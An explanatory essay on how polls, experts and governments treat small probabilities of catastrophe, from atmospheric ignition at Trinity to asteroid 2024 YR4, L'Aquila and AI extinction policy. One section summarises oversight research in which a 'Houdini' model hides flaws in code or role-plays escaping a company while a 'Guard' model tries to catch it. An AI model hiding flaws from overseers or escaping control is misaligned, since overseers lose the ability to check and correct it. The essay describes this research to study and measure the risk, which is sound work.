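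National averages can also hide different trends among political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in the second half of September, when 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Experts who want a law that survives a change of government should worry more about this growing partisan divide than about a low average.

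Distrust is a further obstacle. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People are therefore less likely to believe warnings from inside those companies, unless they see a researcher who criticises an employer as on their side.

### Concern, priority and action

Quinnipiac also found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People favoured a remedy when a pollster offered one, even without Coxon naming it.

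Agreeing with a pollster that AI is likely to cause human extinction takes little effort, though, and few voters who do so treat AI as a top issue. The Argument asked 3,008 voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. In total, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% who held that belief and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, and rounding could account for the difference between that and the 6% of voters overall. Judging by these figures, believing that AI will probably kill everyone has almost no effect on whether someone treats it as a leading political issue.

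Some of these people may not have meant what they said. It is easy to answer "likely" in a survey without much thought, just as it was easy for the graduates to say 2% before they later said 1 in 30 million. Others may believe their answer and be afraid, but think that no politician can do anything about it.

It is less strange than SmarterArticles suggests for people who expect AI to destroy humanity to keep using chatbots. A person who gives up chatbots loses a tool that 85% of users in the October 2025 survey found at least somewhat helpful, and barely changes the risk of extinction. Voting and campaigning are better tests of whether people act on the belief, because both can change what every company has to do.

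Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI and robots have already changed people's work. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a higher priority for voters.

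## How governments use small probabilities

Officials sometimes have to act on a small chance of disaster whether or not voters care about it. Asteroid agencies have agreed in advance how large a chance will make them act. More often, an expert or adviser has decided on the spot what counts as small enough. The best-known story of this is about the first nuclear test.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

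In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

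A fire like this can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the test, and found that the losses exceed the gains however hot the air gets. They admitted a distant possibility that burning might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no probability for it.

The famous figure of about three in a million appeared in a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been higher than that, and that it came out slightly lower. When a physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints both Buck's passage and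 Bethe's reply.

In that reply, Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he suggested instead that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", according to the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Adrian Kent thinks Buck probably reported the conversation correctly, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless. But he agrees that nobody could have calculated such a figure from the physics. In a memoir published three years before Buck's article, Compton had told the story without a number and said he wanted a firm conclusion that the bomb couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

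The figure of three in a million is therefore better evidence of what Compton thought acceptable than of how dangerous the test was. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, which might have seemed tolerable in a war that had killed tens of millions. Later writers have misquoted the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher than Horgan's.

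Bethe's language had also become firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to *Time*, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". People who heard this could reasonably have thought there was a small chance of it. He noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the public was already discussing the danger (Bethe 1946), so Buck's feature revived an existing worry.

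When the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air or sea came up again in 1975, the US Energy Research and Development Administration asked a weapons laboratory to check. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air that assumed nitrogen fuses far more easily than it does. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most readily, didn't sustain fusion either. Like the RAND team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone, the laboratory tested the mechanism without estimating a probability.

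Even a proof that something is impossible can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument rules out disaster if it is correct, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is one in a million, all of it from the possibility of error. Weapons physicists made a serious error in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had treated one form of lithium as inert. The argument that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere leaves room for much larger errors than that, which is a better reason to trust it than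 Bethe's confidence.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the late 1990s, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it consumed the earth. Brookhaven commissioned a report from physicists, who thought theory made this all but impossible. They also noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

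The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on the danger. Under the physicists' more cautious assumptions, the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, depending on the details. In the first version of their report, the physicists wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". But with 6 billion people alive, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

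The physicists removed the reassurance after Adrian Kent criticised it, and a better calculation cut the limits by a factor of ten. They had claimed only that the Moon's survival couldn't show the chance was below 1 in 10,000, not that it was that high. But according to Kent, the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to have it approved again. The collider started up in 2000 and did no harm.

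Adrian Kent's main complaint is that nobody had decided beforehand how small the chance had to be. He calculated that a limit consistent with how regulators treat radiation would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Compton's supposed limit for a single test was three billion times higher. Few people would insist on either figure, but the gap shows how much the limit depends on who chooses it. Kent recommends that governments, advised by experts with no stake in the experiment, agree on a limit before anybody proposes a risky one.

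### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made a start in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models play games against each other. In one game a model called the Houdini tried to hide a flaw in a computer program, and in another it role-played an escape from a company. A second model, the Guard, tried to stop it.

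They then used the results to model a plan for controlling very capable AI. People would use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that went well, the stronger model would oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to work, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, on a rating scale like the one for chess players, the best version of the plan succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, where a judge who guessed would have done almost as well. It succeeded 10% of the time in the game with the hidden flaw and 9.4% in the escape game.

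Engels and colleagues don't present these figures as the Compton constant, and write that researchers would need more realistic tests first. But Tegmark said he had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). This figure is close to the failure rate in two of the four games. A reader would naturally take it for a measurement of real AI, but games between much weaker models can't provide one.

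The paper also shows how repetition adds to the risk. If the chance of losing control is p with each new generation of AI, humanity has only an even chance of still being in control after log(0.5) / log(1 − p) generations. For p = 10% this is 6.6 generations, or just over three years if a new generation arrives every six months. For Compton's three in a million it is about 115,000 years. So a limit that seems strict for one experiment may be too loose for something companies repeat twice a year.

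Tegmark wants all the companies to do the calculation, because he thinks an agreed figure would create political pressure to act on it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, according to PC Gamer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work as promising. The proposal's name is unfortunate, since Compton probably never had a calculated probability. The comparison also makes AI risk estimates seem better grounded than they are, because physicists could measure how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nobody can yet measure how hard a superintelligent system would try to escape.

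### An asteroid that reached 3%

Asteroid agencies have the agreed limits that Adrian Kent wanted. Two international groups set up on the United Nations' recommendation use them.

| Chance of impact | Size and timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Wider than 10 metres | The warning network notifies governments |
| Over 1% | Wider than 50 metres, within 50 years | Space agencies start studying missions to deflect it |
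| Over 10% | Wider than 20 metres, within 20 years | Governments should start planning for an impact on the ground |

The public sees a simpler measure, the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT devised and astronomers adopted in 1999. It runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe) and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. An asteroid that could destroy a city reaches level 3 when its chance of impact passes 1%. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* explains that it can't reach level 4 just by becoming more likely to hit, because that level is for asteroids that could devastate a region. Defining levels by both chance and damage avoids some of the ambiguity of Christiano's "high risk".

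Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was about 40 to 90 metres wide, on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January the chance passed 1%, the warning network issued its notice and the asteroid went to level 3. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) published the following estimates over the next month.

| Date in 2025 | ESA | NASA |
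|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% | – |
| 6 February | 1.8% | – |
| 18 February | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 19 February | – | 1.5% |
| 20 February | – | 0.28% |
| 24–25 February | 0.001% | 0.004% |

NASA's figures come from Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?*, except for the 0.28%, which comes from CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*. The chance nearly tripled in three weeks, then fell almost to zero in one week. The estimate should rise and then fall like this when an asteroid is going to miss, though someone following the news might have concluded that the astronomers had blundered.

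Suppose observations show that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every position equally likely, and Earth is on that line. The chance of impact is 1 in 100, or 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If the line shrinks until Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

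The rise doesn't mean that the first estimate was too low. When the line was 100 Earth-widths long, there was a 32% chance that Earth would still be on it once it had shrunk to 32. The average of the possible later estimates was 0.32 × 3.1% + 0.68 × 0%, which is 1% again. But a small rise is always the most likely next step. If the line shrinks from 100 to 99, there is a 99% chance that Earth stays on it and the estimate rises to 1.01%, and a 1% chance that the estimate drops to zero. So the estimate tends to rise gradually and then fall sharply. In practice, astronomers consider the middle of the line more likely than the ends, which is why the fall took several days.

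In its update of 6 February, ESA told readers to expect the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 to rise and then fall if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. On 18 February, when the probability set a record for an asteroid of that size, ESA (2025) repeated that a rise was expected because Earth filled more of the shrinking region where the asteroid might pass. A week later, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described the episode as an "expected and understood pattern". Readers of the earlier updates had good reason to believe this.

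The press mostly relayed the explanation. Binzel told Smithsonian magazine that the number might "bounce around, even increase" before ending at zero, and when it fell he emailed the magazine, "That's zero folks!" Keeping up with the changing estimates was a bigger problem. Hours after Scientific American published a story about the record 3.1%, it had to add a note that the chance was now 1.5% (*‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again*, 2025). "City killer" was a fair description of the possible damage, and more useful than a comparison with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would have been.

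Astronomers have since ruled out an impact with Earth. When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon on the same date, according to ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?*. Ground-based telescopes can't track it again until 2028.

An AI researcher can't make the same promise about p(doom). Astronomers knew that a few more weeks of observations would mostly settle the question, and they had seen this happen with other asteroids. If someone's p(doom) rises from 10% to 30%, the public can't tell whether that person has learned something or just feels more pessimistic.

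### L'Aquila: a small chance becomes no danger

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was frightening residents with predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists don't accept. On 30 March a stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, hit the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent leading experts to meet there the next day. In a phone call the police recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

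The experts met for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the great 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that nobody could rule it out. That was a reasonable summary, though it gave no figure. A 1988 study of earthquake swarms in other parts of Italy had found that a major earthquake followed about 2% of medium-sized shocks.

Residents heard a different message in a television interview recorded before the meeting. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The scientific claim was wrong, because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1,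 so a few months of small shocks barely reduce the strain on a fault.

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 in the morning on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila had a tradition of spending the night outdoors after a tremor. Two noticeable shocks came in the hours before the earthquake, and relatives of the dead later testified that people had stayed in bed because officials had reassured them.

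In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the danger superficially and giving people false comfort. Headlines around the world reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which the prosecutors had explicitly denied. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for only some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

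The appeal court seems right to distinguish "unlikely, but we can't rule it out", which was accurate, from the inaccurate "no danger". However, the experts left the public statement to officials who had wanted a calming message before anyone had discussed the evidence. A spokesman who had just read "about 2%" would find it awkward to say "no danger", so a percentage might have made the change in wording harder to miss.

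A 2% probability wouldn't have justified evacuating the city, because 49 in 50 evacuations after such shocks would have been false alarms. But it could easily have justified telling people in old stone houses to keep sleeping outdoors when they felt a tremor, which took little effort. The probability needed to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome it is. After the earthquake, an international commission appointed by the Italian government recommended choosing measures in advance for different levels of probability.

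### Do numbers change officials' decisions?

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published experiments in 2017 in which American national-security professionals read about risky proposals, such as a drone strike or a hostage rescue, and decided whether to support them. Some participants saw the key judgements in words and others saw them as percentages.

Friedman and colleagues found that people who saw percentages were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering further information first. Many officials had feared that precise numbers would instead make decision-makers overconfident and quick to act. President Kennedy might also have been less willing to support the Bay of Pigs invasion, and more interested in learning more first, if he had seen its chance of success as a number.

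The officials were worse at estimating probabilities than at using them. Asking participants to give their own estimates as percentages made them more overconfident, particularly those whose judgement was already poorest. The researchers think training could correct this. Until it does, the results suggest that ministers should ask trained forecasters for probabilities and be wary of making their own estimates.

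These results may not apply to extinction. The chances of success in a rescue mission are usually far from 0% and 100%, while officials weighing extinction by AI might have to compare 0.1% with 5%. It is also unclear which choice officials would consider risky. Seeing a number might make a minister more cautious about whichever choice they see as the gamble, whether that is allowing superintelligence to be built or banning it.

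### What leaders have said about extinction by AI

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published less than four months earlier, in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She then called for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC and offered to let AI start-ups use Europe's supercomputers. It was not clear from these proposals whether she thought the chance of extinction from AI was one in ten or one in a million.

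Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite her speech as an example of extinction scenarios already shaping policy. They think many of the papers rest on bold claims with little support, and would rather regulators looked at how companies build and use AI today. The speech is good evidence that the statement reached the top of European politics, but weaker evidence that it affected law, because the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before most politicians had heard that AI might cause extinction.

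Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave a fuller warning that October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and that some experts thought this would never happen. He then said it was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". In the same speech he announced a government institute to test advanced AI and said he wouldn't rush to regulate.

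Sunak's advice not to lose sleep over AI "right now" resembles the advice to L'Aquila residents to have a glass of wine, but it was easier to defend. He had described the danger before he played it down, and he mentioned that experts disagreed. More importantly, worry could have led a L'Aquila resident to sleep in the car, where they would have been safer, but lying awake over AI protects nobody. The weakness of his advice was that "right now" didn't indicate what would have to change before people should worry.

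When Hubinger's estimate made the news in September 2026, politicians had a figure they could respond to. Axios's explainer the next day left out the figure and reported that researchers had acknowledged, in Scribner's words, a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. That phrase fits both Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Compton's three in a million, so an official could do nothing with it.

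Responses in the United States didn't depend on any particular estimate of the probability of extinction. Congress was considering several bills, including a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies at the time, partly because politicians worried that rules would help China. Banning superintelligence permanently implies a far larger danger than requiring safety tests, but the debate was about China and the speed of progress.

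### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his plans. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will ask it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact's principles are that people stay in control, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts check their work, and that the technology does good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

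Burnham warned of a loss of control, but he gave no probability or date and didn't mention extinction. He was clearer than most politicians about the source of his concern, citing talks with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had set up under a slightly different name. At his request, the institute published its briefing as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

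This claim is about evidence, so a reliable proof would refute it. It justifies some of Burnham's plans, such as independent testing, but is too vague to settle whether companies should train a more powerful model.

Burnham's office gave no number when it warned that "it looks like we could be approaching" the moment when AI develops with little or no human involvement. ABC News still dropped the hedge in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which describes the world as already at that point.

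Burnham was much more specific about familiar dangers. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. His government promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the Budget had put £500 million into testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences.

### Has any government set a limit?

No government appears to have set a maximum acceptable probability that AI will cause human extinction or escape human control. Governments have written other numbers into AI law, and it is useful to compare these with the limits for older dangers.

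| Danger | Official figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Over 1% leads to a warning | Probability |
| Damage to a reactor's core | Below 1 in 10,000 a year, a US goal | Probability |
| AI in the European Union | Over 10²⁵ calculations in training brings extra duties | Computing power |
| AI in California | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Size of the harm |

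California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". It defines how severe a catastrophe must be but sets no numerical threshold for its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand and both comply with the law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable. This left the decision to the people building the technology, as Adrian Kent objected had happened with the collider.

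A government could easily set a limit on the chance that AI causes human extinction, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had met it. Stuart Russell has already suggested a limit of one in 100 million. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was at its highest, ESA put it at 2.8% and NASA at 3.1%, so it made no difference which agency a government believed. For AI, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would disagree about whether a company had met almost any limit between 1% and 99%.

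Engels and colleagues hope that better experiments will eventually narrow that range. Meanwhile, a regulator can set limits on things it can measure, such as how often a model escapes from a test environment or how often its overseers miss a hidden flaw. Reactor regulators similarly set rules for pumps and pipes as well as a goal for the whole plant. Using such measurements to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is harder, though. The Reactor Safety Study's estimates of pump failures were far better than its estimates of meltdowns. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
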